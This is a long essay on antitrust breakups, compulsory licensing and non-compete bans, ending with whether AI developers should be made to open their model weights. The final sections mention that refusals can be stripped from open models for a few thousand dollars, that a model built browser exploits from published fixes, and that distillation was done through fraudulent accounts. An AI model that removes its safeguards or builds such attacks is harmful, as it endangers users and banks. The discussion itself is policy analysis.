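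Some of the early rise in patents was a rush to file. The number of patents jumped in 1952 while their average quality dropped, and quality took a few years to recover. Firms with no link to IG Farben drove most of the increase. Those working on similar technology responded more than those selling the same products, so Poege thinks ideas spread from the successors to firms with similar technology. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst stayed in the same broad fields but specialised within them. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, adds that more suppliers entered and prices fell.

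The same people owned shares in every successor, so a price war between Bayer and BASF would have cost them money on both sides. Poege suspects that this discouraged all-out competition, and that his results may therefore understate what a breakup could achieve. If he is right, giving shareholders stock in every piece preserves their fortunes and also weakens the competition that a breakup is supposed to create.

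### Why the general studies disagree

Crandall and Winston reviewed six landmark cases, including Standard Oil and AT&T, and found little evidence that any of them helped consumers. The 1911 breakup of American Tobacco left three large cigarette companies, which competed through advertising and for decades earned about the same rate of profit as the old trust had. After the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling against the Hollywood studios, five of them gave up their cinemas, but ticket prices rose 36% over the next ten years while prices in general rose 20%.

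They blame slow lawsuits and badly designed remedies. By the time a court acts, the market has often changed, as it had in oil. They conclude the authorities should prosecute only the most blatant offences until economists can show which cases work. Crandall had worked as a consultant for Microsoft and several telecommunications companies, which he disclosed. Their examples are real, but television arrived in the same years as the cinema ruling, and they had no way to show how ticket prices would have changed without it.

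In the same issue of the journal, the legal scholar Jonathan Baker replied with *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (2003). He cites challenges to price-fixing, mergers and monopolies that he thinks helped the public. He also looks at how American companies behaved when enforcement was weak and how companies behave under other countries' laws. In a 2008 reprint, Baker concludes that the benefits appear far larger than the costs, mainly because the law discourages companies from harmful conduct.

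Crandall and Winston answer that Baker relies on episodes from before deregulation and foreign competition made American markets tougher, and that he never measures deterrence properly. They add that fear of a lawsuit could also discourage useful mergers and price cuts. The objection about measuring deterrence is fair, but it also applies to their own review. A company that decides not to fix prices leaves no court case to study, so a review of cases alone will always miss that benefit.

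Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. For cases about past misconduct in local industries, they compared the affected industry with the same industry in other states and found that employment rose by 5.4% and the number of new businesses by 4.1%. These gains lasted, and payrolls grew even more than employment.

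Babina and colleagues could not observe prices directly, but sales grew by less than employment, and in the 2023 version they infer that companies were producing more and charging less. Workers' share of income also rose, which is relevant to whether competition spreads wealth. The national gain could be smaller than estimated if some jobs moved from neighbouring states, because the comparison would count each move twice.

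The studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Crandall and Winston asked whether prices fell after a few famous national cases, usually by comparing the years before and after. Babina and colleagues asked whether local industries grew after thousands of mostly obscure cases, using other states to estimate what would have happened without them. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted inventions, which Crandall and Winston barely considered. A breakup could have no immediate effect on prices and still lead to better products ten years later.

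The two sides do contradict each other on price-fixing. Crandall and Winston rely partly on a 1993 study of 25 cases, in which prices rose by an average of 7% in the four years after the indictment. *Comment on Crandall and Winston* objects that the studies they chose make up less than 2% of the research on how price-fixing affects prices. Babina and colleagues' much larger sample also points towards a benefit from enforcement.

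It cannot show whether breakups work, though, because the lawsuits it covers almost never led to one. Watzinger and Schnitzer count AT&T's as the only breakup of an American monopolist in the past century. Crandall's *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) found only four or five breakup orders in the Sherman Act's history against single companies that had not grown by merger or conspiracy.

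### The evidence still missing

Economists could still compare the AT&T breakup with Canada, where Bell Canada had to open its lines in 1993 but stayed whole. If patents in telephone technology also surged there afterward, the access rule probably caused most of the increase in the United States. If they did not, the case for splitting a company becomes much stronger. New American examples are unlikely to come soon, since an appeals court reversed an order to split Microsoft and judges have recently refused to break up Google.

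Share registers and estate records could show whether the main owners of a divided company ended up richer or poorer than the owners of similar companies that stayed whole. Neither Watzinger and Schnitzer nor Poege studied this. Until someone does, the best guide is the arithmetic of the share exchange, which implies that a breakup reduces an owner's fortune only if it ends monopoly profits the owner was still collecting.

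Today's founders often hold shares with extra votes, so a breakup that distributes shares can leave them in control of both companies, while a sale can transfer control to someone else. Suppose a court made Meta give Instagram to its shareholders as a new company with the same classes of shares. Mark Zuckerberg would have 60.8% of the votes in both companies and could appoint both boards. If the court instead made Meta sell Instagram to an independent buyer for $100 billion, he would lose all say over Instagram, although his 13.5% of Meta would still entitle him to about $13.5 billion of the proceeds.

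An AI developer would also be harder to divide than IG Farben, which had at least 25 research laboratories spread across Germany. Each successor company could receive a copy of the developer's best model, much as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst received licences to the old patents. But a court would have to divide one research team and one supply of computing power, and it is unclear whether each part would be large enough to train the next model.

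## Does forced sharing of know-how work? Bell Labs, non-compete bans and China's joint ventures

The companies that the Allies carved out of IG Farben received its factories as well as free licences to its patents, so we can't tell from their later success how much the licences alone helped. The effect of licensing is easier to isolate in AT&T's 1956 settlement, which required its Bell System to license its patents to almost anyone who asked but did not break it up.

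### The Bell patents

The Justice Department sued in 1949 because Bell bought its telephone equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to license patents to competitors. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three rival companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories for military research, lobbied against the breakup. The Attorney General eventually asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and Bell offered its patents.

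The consent decree of January 1956 made 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, free to any applicant except three large companies that already exchanged patents with Bell. It let Bell charge reasonable royalties on later patents and barred it from every business except telecommunications. Because Bell Labs had done so much basic science and war work, 58% of the patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell sold nothing.

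Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on these patents by counting citations, since a new patent had to cite the earlier ones it drew on even when those were free to use. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations up to 1949.

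Until 1954, other companies cited Bell's patents and the matched patents equally often. From 1955 to 1960 they cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the matched patents. Across all 7,820 patents, that is roughly 940 extra citations. The rise began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had already proposed the licences in 1954. It ended around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

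To check whether a general boom in electronics could explain the rise in citations, Watzinger and colleagues looked at four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents. These companies made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents but did not cite them more often after 1955. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not cause the rise either.

Individuals and small companies that were new to patenting accounted for around 70% of the increase in citations. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everybody else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1–6% of a product's price and offered better terms to companies with useful patents to trade, which newcomers rarely had.

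Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, doubts that the decree deserves the credit, arguing that it only formalised what AT&T already did. A fee built into regulated telephone charges funded Bell Labs, so it had little reason to seek royalties, and AT&T bought so much electrical equipment that it gained whenever suppliers improved on its research. In April 1952, nearly four years before the decree, Bell taught the transistor to more than 100 people from 40 companies at a nine-day symposium that included a factory visit. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance.

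The citations partly support Langlois. Inventors began to build on the transistor patents in 1953, and the pace barely changed in 1956, when the royalty fell from 2% to nothing. But Bell was already fighting the lawsuit in 1952, and its managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices. Langlois's account also doesn't fit the other patents well. Small companies started citing those patents more after the decree, while companies that already had access did not. That would not have happened if the decree had changed nothing.

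### Permission without customers

The lawsuit was meant to open the telephone equipment market, but Watzinger and colleagues found almost no extra invention there. Small, new inventors increased their yearly citations to each Bell patent by 0.011 outside telecommunications and by 0.003 inside it, and the latter increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Telephone technology still had room for new inventions, since Bell's own patenting in the field continued as before.

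Other manufacturers could not sell the product because Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had called licensing "only good window dressing" two years before he approved the settlement.

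A licence therefore helps firms that can still reach customers. A maker of hearing aids or measuring instruments could use Bell's inventions and sell to anybody, but a telephone maker could not. The government sued again in 1974, and competition in telephone equipment grew rapidly only after the settlement that broke up AT&T.

### German chemistry in American hands

Licensing also works slowly when the new users have to learn a trade. During the First World War the United States confiscated thousands of German-owned patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed some of them to American firms on behalf of the government. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compares 336 narrow fields that contained at least one of 727 licensed chemical patents with almost 7,000 that contained none, and estimates that licensing raised American invention by about 20%.

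French inventors, who could not use the licences, did not patent more in the same fields, so a worldwide surge in those kinds of chemistry is unlikely to explain the increase. However, American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow. Moser and Voena checked this by using the patents available for licensing instead of those that firms licensed, and still found an increase.

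The full effect of confiscating German patents took eight or nine years to appear. Du Pont's early batches of indigo dye came out green. In 1923 a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried in a court test to make cincophen, a gout drug, from the confiscated patents and failed. BASF's patent omitted essential details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and American firms needed nearly a decade to copy it.

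Du Pont's later record suggests that firms closed the gap by making the products. Licences that Du Pont held raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by others did, so its chemists seem to have learned far more from making a product than from having the patents available in their industry.

### Xerox and its Japanese rivals

Unlike Bell, Xerox did not own its customers, and its monopoly rested mainly on more than 2,000 patents covering plain-paper copiers. It refused to license them and immediately sued IBM for bringing out a rival machine in 1970. Xerox had almost 95% of the plain-paper market when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint in 1972.

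Under a 1975 consent decree, Xerox had to license all its copier patents, including foreign ones and any issued up to 1981. Each company got its first three licences free, and after that Xerox could charge no more than 1.5% of the company's revenue. Xerox also had to drop its patent lawsuits. Between 1972 and 1977, prices fell by more than 30%, and Xerox's share of newly placed machines fell from nearly 100% to under 20%. The decree cannot explain all of that, because IBM and Litton were selling copiers before it.

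Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared narrow technology groups where Xerox had a large share of the patents with groups in the same broader field where it had few or none. After 1975, other companies filed about 160 more patents a year in the groups where Xerox had a large share. The increase was only 1.4%, though these groups also cover many products other than copiers.

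Japanese companies accounted for about three-quarters of the increase, while the change among American companies was too small to distinguish from zero. Canon, Ricoh, Konica and others already had experience with copier technology. Start-ups had no measurable gain. Newcomers had benefited most from the Bell decree, probably because Bell's patents opened up new industries, whereas Xerox's patents were most useful to firms that were already close to making a copier.

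The Japanese firms also had a better plan than IBM and Kodak. They made small, cheap desktop copiers, which Xerox barely offered, while IBM and Kodak went after the large, fast machines that Xerox dominated, according to Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026). An article in Competition Policy International (2019) notes that Xerox had mostly improved the speed and quality of copying, while entrants introduced document feeders and the small "convenience copier". American offices got cheaper machines, but the result would have disappointed a government that hoped to help its own manufacturers.

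### Do owners stop inventing?

Schumpeter's objection, that companies will do less research if they must share the results, fits some of these cases better than others.

| Case | Others' invention | The owner's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1956 | 17% more citations to Bell's patents, but hardly any rise in telephone equipment | Built on its own patents slightly less, and moved its research towards telephones |
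| German chemical patents, from 1919 | About 20% more American patents in licensed fields | About 28% more German patents in licensed fields |
| Xerox, 1975 | About 160 more patents a year, mostly Japanese | 16 to 30 fewer patents a year |

Bell kept investing, and its laboratories grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. This is only weak evidence that forced sharing doesn't discourage research, because regulators set the profit that AT&T could earn and let it recover its costs from telephone users. Most of the licensed patents were also in industries that the decree barred Bell from entering, so licensing them lost it royalties but no sales.

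The German result is more surprising. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) analyses 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. In fields where Americans had taken licences, German inventors' filings rose after 1918 by about three patents a year more than in other fields, from an earlier average of just under eleven. The rise was smaller, at 17%, for patents that owners renewed for at least five years, so some of the extra patents were probably defensive and of little value.

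The companies that had lost patents also invented more in those fields than other German companies did. Their increase was 35% if the count stops before the largest of them merged into IG Farben, and 91% if it continues to 1930. Baten and colleagues think that new American competition pushed them to invent, since the rise was largest where there had been little competition before. In azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting instead fell from about 29 patents a year to 24, possibly because German dye makers had too much capacity after the war.

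The German firms lost only their American patents and kept their rights at home. A government that made a company share its technology in every market would take much more from it. Of the three cases, only Xerox, which had to share worldwide, clearly invented less in its main business, and that drop was much smaller than the rise in other companies' inventing.

In all three cases the order also came as a surprise, after the owners had done the research. Suppose a product costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a year while nobody can copy it, so its maker breaks even after five years. Xerox's first successful plain-paper copier went on sale in 1959, 16 years before the decree, and a maker with 16 years would earn $3.2 billion. If a law made every company share after three years, the maker would earn only $600 million and lose money, unless licence fees or its head start made up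 the difference. A standing rule with a short delay can therefore discourage research that a one-off order against an old monopoly would barely affect. Buterin wants a standing rule, so the good results of these decrees support him only if the delay is long enough or the royalties high enough.

### Letting engineers leave

Bell's symposium and the engineers who left the company both spread know-how that patents could not convey. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor at Bell Labs, joined Texas Instruments in 1953. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, set up his own company in California, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of the eight later started Intel. California had refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872, so Shockley could not have used one to stop them.

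A survey by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that 18% of American workers had a non-compete clause in 2014. Banning these clauses removes a legal tool for keeping know-how inside a company, though it doesn't force any company to publish what it knows.

Michigan began allowing non-competes in 1985, when legislators rewriting its antitrust law repealed its ban, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that the state's inventors then became about 8% less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes. Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and four colleagues (2022) estimate that those workers' moves between jobs rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

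More movement between employers could still reduce invention if companies became less willing to pay for research that an engineer might take to a competitor. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) studied many changes in state law and found that companies did spend more on research when a state made non-competes easier to enforce. Yet over the next ten years the state's inventors produced 16–19% fewer patents, weighted by citations, because fewer people changed jobs or started companies. At least for legal changes of the size that American states have made, the loss of movement reduced invention by more than the extra spending increased it.

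The FTC adopted a nationwide ban on non-competes in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency lacked the power to make such a rule. In September 2025, under new leadership, the FTC dropped its appeal and said it would challenge individual employers instead. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma refuse to enforce nearly all non-competes, while a 2025 Florida law lets employers bind some well-paid staff for up to four years. Even a complete ban would leave companies some ways to slow the spread of know-how, such as trade-secret lawsuits and long notice periods.

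### China's price for market access

From 1994, China required any foreign carmaker that wanted to build cars there to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and own no more than half of it. Volkswagen and General Motors both partnered with SAIC, which belongs to the Shanghai city government. The policy, often called "quid pro quo", gave the Chinese side half of the profits, seats on the board and a chance to learn from its foreign partner.

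The joint ventures did not give the Chinese side the designs, because the foreign parent decided what to bring. Volkswagen built versions of the Santana, a car from the early 1980s, in Shanghai until 2012. BASF similarly withheld details from its patent. Such withholding is hard to prevent by law, because officials cannot easily tell whether a company has taught everything it knows.

Economists disagree about how much the Chinese companies learned. Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li compared car models on many measures of quality and found that a Chinese company's own cars tended to have the same strengths as its foreign partner's, which suggests that knowledge passed between them. Much of it spread through workers who changed employers and through shared parts suppliers, which also helped Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner. The legally required joint ownership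 added only modestly to the improvement in quality.

Sabrina Howell (2018) is more critical. When China tightened its fuel-economy rules in 2009, domestic carmakers responded with lighter, cheaper and less powerful cars instead of better engines, and having a foreign partner did not help. She suspects that easy profits from joint ventures gave the Chinese partners less reason to develop their own technology. Kun Jiang, Wolfgang Keller, Larry Qiu and William Ridley studied joint ventures across Chinese industry from 1998 to 2007 and found gains for the Chinese parent companies and for other firms in the same industry that had no part in the venture.

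Today's car market fits Howell's doubts fairly well. Chinese brands now sell most of the cars in China, and their rise came with electric vehicles. BYD, the biggest of them, grew mainly on its own battery technology, while the large state-owned companies with the most foreign partners relied on foreign brands for years. But BYD also hired from an industry full of engineers and suppliers whom foreign carmakers had trained. Nobody knows how large that industry would have become if foreign carmakers had been free to own their factories outright, since they might have built more.

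China lifted the foreign ownership limit for electric car makers in 2018 and for all passenger car makers in 2022. A law that took effect in 2020 also forbids officials from forcing foreign investors to transfer technology, though foreign companies had long complained that much of the pressure was informal. Know-how now also flows the other way. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to pay about $700 million for a stake in the Chinese firm Xpeng and to develop electric cars with it.

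The joint-venture bargain worked as well as it did because China had a huge market that foreign companies did not want to lose. They would probably stay away from a small country that made the same demand. The bargain also strengthened the Chinese state, which owned many of the Chinese partners, so it spread technology between countries but did little to spread control within China.

### Copyleft, or sharing by contract

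Programmers invented their own way to oblige others to share, without help from governments. Copyright law normally forbids copying or distributing a program without permission. Copyleft licences, which Buterin has come to favour, give that permission on condition that people share their modified versions on the same terms. Richard Stallman wrote the best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in 1989. A permissive licence, by contrast, lets a company take the code, improve it and keep the improvements secret.

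A company that adds a better security feature to a copyleft program and sells devices that run it has to offer its customers the code, and competitors can then put the same feature in their own devices. If the company refuses, it loses its permission to distribute the program, and the copyright holders can sue for infringement. In 2003 programmers discovered that a popular Linksys home router ran on Linux, which is under the GPL, a copyleft license. Linksys published its code under pressure from them, and volunteers turned it into OpenWrt, a system that people still install on routers from many manufacturers.

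This is close to the bargain Buterin would like governments to offer powerful companies, in which those who share their work may use everyone else's. Each addition makes the shared code more valuable, which gives the next company a stronger reason to accept the terms. The licence also avoids the problem Bell's rivals faced in telephone equipment, at least for software that people can install themselves, because users do not need anyone's permission to switch to a modified version.

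However, the duty applies only when somebody distributes a program, so a company that runs modified GPL code on its own servers and sells access to the service can keep its changes private. A stricter version, the Affero GPL of 2007, extends the duty to such services. But it does not stop a rival from writing a new program that works the same way, as Amazon did to compete with MongoDB.

Nobody has to use copyleft code. After a stricter version of the GPL came out in 2007, Apple stopped updating the GPL-licensed command-line program on its Macs, and in 2019 it made a permissively licensed one the default. Small manufacturers, such as router makers, often cannot afford to replace Linux, so they accept its license terms. Copyleft binds the largest companies least because they can more often pay to write their own software.

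## Should AI developers be made to open their models?

The largest AI companies can avoid copyleft, so a government that wanted them to share their models would need a law specifying which parts they must share.

### The parts of a model

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to treating AI as either "open" or "closed", because a developer can publish some components and withhold others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes similar distinctions in a draft transparency law. Under his definitions, an open-source release adds the code and training data to an open-weights release, under a recognised licence.

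| What the developer opens | What an outsider can do with it | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | Send requests and build products on the answers | The model, its price and the right to change or withdraw it |
| Test results and computing power used | Compare models and look for dangers or unfair conduct | Everything needed to run or rebuild the model |
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it and keep a copy for good | The training recipe and a head start on the next model |
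| Code | Study the method and reuse parts of it | The trained model and its data |
| Training data | Look for bias or copied work, and help train a rival model | The computing power that training requires |

A translation company that has a model's weights can train the model further on its own translations and run that version for ten years. But it still has to rent or buy computers and find its own customers, because publishing a model in any form doesn't provide computing power or distribution.

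A law that covers only training data could also miss the most important part of training. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that developers now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. A company could publish every document used to train its model and still keep those environments secret.

None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller release is possible by publishing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

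### Few proposals would require release

No major government makes AI developers publish their weights, and few people have proposed that one should. The broadest proposal, in Jake Gold's open letter to Anthropic's chief executive, would cover the weights of every model a company offers to the public. Buterin's tax would charge companies for keeping technology closed but not forbid it. The Justice Department has asked a court to open the code of Google's advertising auction, but no antitrust authority has made a similar request about a leading AI model.

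Researchers at Yale have suggested using copyright law to make AI models more open. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, courts could treat a model trained on open-source code as a derivative work, and its developer would have to publish key information about its architecture and training data. This would extend copyleft to AI and reach most large models, because they learn to program partly from open-source code. The plan works only if training on that code is not fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. That condition may not hold, because in June 2025 two California judges accepted fair use as a defence for training on books.

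Most American bills would make developers disclose information about their models without requiring them to release the models. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in the House in 2026, would make developers of the largest models disclose more about how they build them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*. *New Bill Would Force Proprietary AI Transparency While Exempting Open Source*, which appears to describe the same bill, reports that the FTC would set the requirements and that fully open-source models would be exempt. The exemption is only a small reward for openness, because filling in a disclosure form costs a company far less than giving away its best product.

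Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead give developers some protection from lawsuits if they published a description of each model's data sources, uses and limitations, and justified anything they withheld as proprietary. They would not have to open the model, as CryptoNewz (2025) points out. The European Union already requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It also encourages but does not require open release, by giving freely licensed models lighter duties.

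Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, wants AI companies to disclose their test results and the computing power they used in training, but for a different purpose. A cloud company that also builds models could deny its rivals computing power and claim it needed the chips itself. If its own model had stopped improving and it kept training the model on chips it could have rented out at a profit, the disclosures would give antitrust officials a reason to investigate. Slawson would let companies keep their algorithms secret and share the required information only with regulators.

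American officials have mostly encouraged voluntary release. Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief in September 2025, said that a truly open model could remove a significant barrier for start-ups (Bloomberg Law, *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says*, 2025). The software industry made its case for open models in a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which says that open-source software now supports most of the internet. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because companies that download a free one often rent cloud computers to run it.

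### What voluntary release has achieved

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

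These figures depend heavily on the date of comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's average of four months is therefore more stable. Neither measure counts models that companies have built but not released.

The gap may be wider on tests that developers cannot study in advance. In *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post using 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap also varies by task. Mozilla found in September 2026 that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 led in building websites but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 points in professional office work. On that rating scale, which works like the one for chess players, a 92-point lead means graders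 would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers most often named the cost of computers and other infrastructure as an obstacle (27%), while 17% said the models were not good enough.

Usage figures conflict because they cover different markets. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of the eight were Chinese. Yet research that Brookings cites found that closed models had about 80% of all usage. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare and switch models, so it probably overstates the share of open ones. Its figures do show that many developers choose an open model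 when switching is easy.

### Chinese models in American companies

The clearest picture of how companies use these models comes from a joint report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. They published it on 20 November 2026 through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, after a seven-month investigation of the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

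Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says its AI work overall runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and neither it nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything.

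Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that the Chinese models could offer lower costs, competitive abilities and more room for customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They worry about repeating the experience with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought its products because they were cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them.

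*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 House recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and start an American open-weight initiative. Congress has not enacted them. Earlier in the year, Washington debated a wider ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

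By Raschka's figures, a federal contractor that had to replace Kimi with Ergo under the proposed ban would go from 93 days behind the frontier to 177. The chairmen found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Companies have not had time to show whether Ergo is cheap enough to replace the Chinese models.

### Who gained control?

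Airbnb and DoorDash gained some real control. Unlike API customers, they can alter their models, run them on servers of their choice and keep using them if a Chinese developer changes its terms. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one model inside a larger system would take about six months to replace.

Open weights also limit what a developer can charge. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its own service's price for text the model writes by 2.3 to 4.6 times. A customer with the weights could run the model on another company's computers at that company's price.

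But voluntary release gives companies control only of the models they download. A few developers, and the government that regulates them, still control the next ones. According to the chairmen, some Chinese developers' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb could keep using today's Qwen indefinitely, but after two years without new versions its model would be far behind its competitors'.

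The pace of release may also depend on the closed companies. The chairmen cite federal investigations, which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy some of their abilities. If American companies learned to stop this, open models might fall further behind. A law that forced only American companies to publish weights would give their Chinese rivals free access to abilities that some of them now obtain by deception.

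Much of the remaining control goes to companies that run open models for others. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, one such host, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. A host that competes with ten others has little power over its customers, but each host still needs chips and a data centre.

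Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source development "only an imperfect substitute" for other competition, because an application that replaces OpenAI's model with a free one still depends just as much on cloud and chip companies. Mozilla's survey supports their view, since developers complained most about the cost of infrastructure.

They may have underrated how quickly small models catch up, however. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within about a year. Small users who can accept abilities that are about a year old can therefore avoid the cloud companies altogether, though they still have to buy the card. In September 2026 the best open model that fitted on one such card was 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, and the best that fitted on one server was 10 points below.

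States have also gained from open models. In July 2026 a tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre required DeepSeek's model, and another military project was to use models from four Chinese developers on a network not connected to the internet. Some American companies use the same families of models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks China's open ecosystem lets it innovate near the frontier despite its shortage of chips, according to The News International's *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Publishing a model therefore weakens the developer's control over companies and citizens, but it may strengthen governments, which Buterin fears as much as he fears large companies.

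Elon Musk's SpaceX plans to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Outlook India, and Cursor's flagship model is built on a base model that Moonshot released to everyone. Open access to that model helped the start-up challenge larger companies, but most of the resulting fortune will go to its owners. Supporters of a wealth tax could reasonably cite this as a reason to tax large fortunes even where technology is open.

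### What attackers gain

A developer can respond to misuse of a closed model by banning the user, changing the model or shutting it down, but it cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article sympathetic to open models, accepts that they are easier to misuse and that outsiders can sometimes remove the models' refusals with trivial effort. The House chairmen say that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model takes a few thousand dollars of computing power.

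This matters more as models get better at finding and exploiting software flaws. NIST, the American standards institute, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested it on security fixes that the makers of a popular web browser had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

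Evidence of harm also comes from outside the laboratory. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is only one series of attacks, and a closed model might not have prevented it, since criminals also use closed services through stolen or false accounts, but the operator of a closed service would have had a chance to notice.

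Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber gap in October was six to seven months, so the chairmen go too far when they write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But they are right that a gap of this size provides little safety. In September an American developer found GLM-5.3 comparable at building attacks to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before. The developer competes with open models, so it has a reason to stress their dangers, but its comparison fits the independent measurements fairly well.

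Defenders can use the same models. A hospital can run an open model on its own network to look for flaws without sending its code to another company. Whether this makes up for the help to attackers depends on how fast people install repairs, and the browser test suggests they are often too slow. Attacks on banks do serious damage, but societies recover from them, so these cases fall far short of supporting Bostrom's fear that a single user could destroy civilisation.

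### Delay, vetting and public models

Goldstein and Salib think a little market power may be good for AI, since the industry is highly innovative and has only a few large developers. Requiring developers to publish a model's weights a year after its launch would leave most of that power in place, because the best open models are already only three or four months behind the best closed ones.

For the same reason, the rule would add little while voluntary releases continue. Every closed model on sale in December 2025 scores lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. The rule would be more useful as insurance in case Beijing restricted exports or Congress barred the Chinese models. It would also help customers who depend on one model, such as those whose applications OpenAI disrupted when it changed access to GPT-3.5.

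Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have the same tool, but it would not have protected the users in Epoch AI's browser test. Developers publish new fixes all the time, so an attacker who receives a strong model six months late can start with that week's fixes. Sending updates to users faster would help more than delay.

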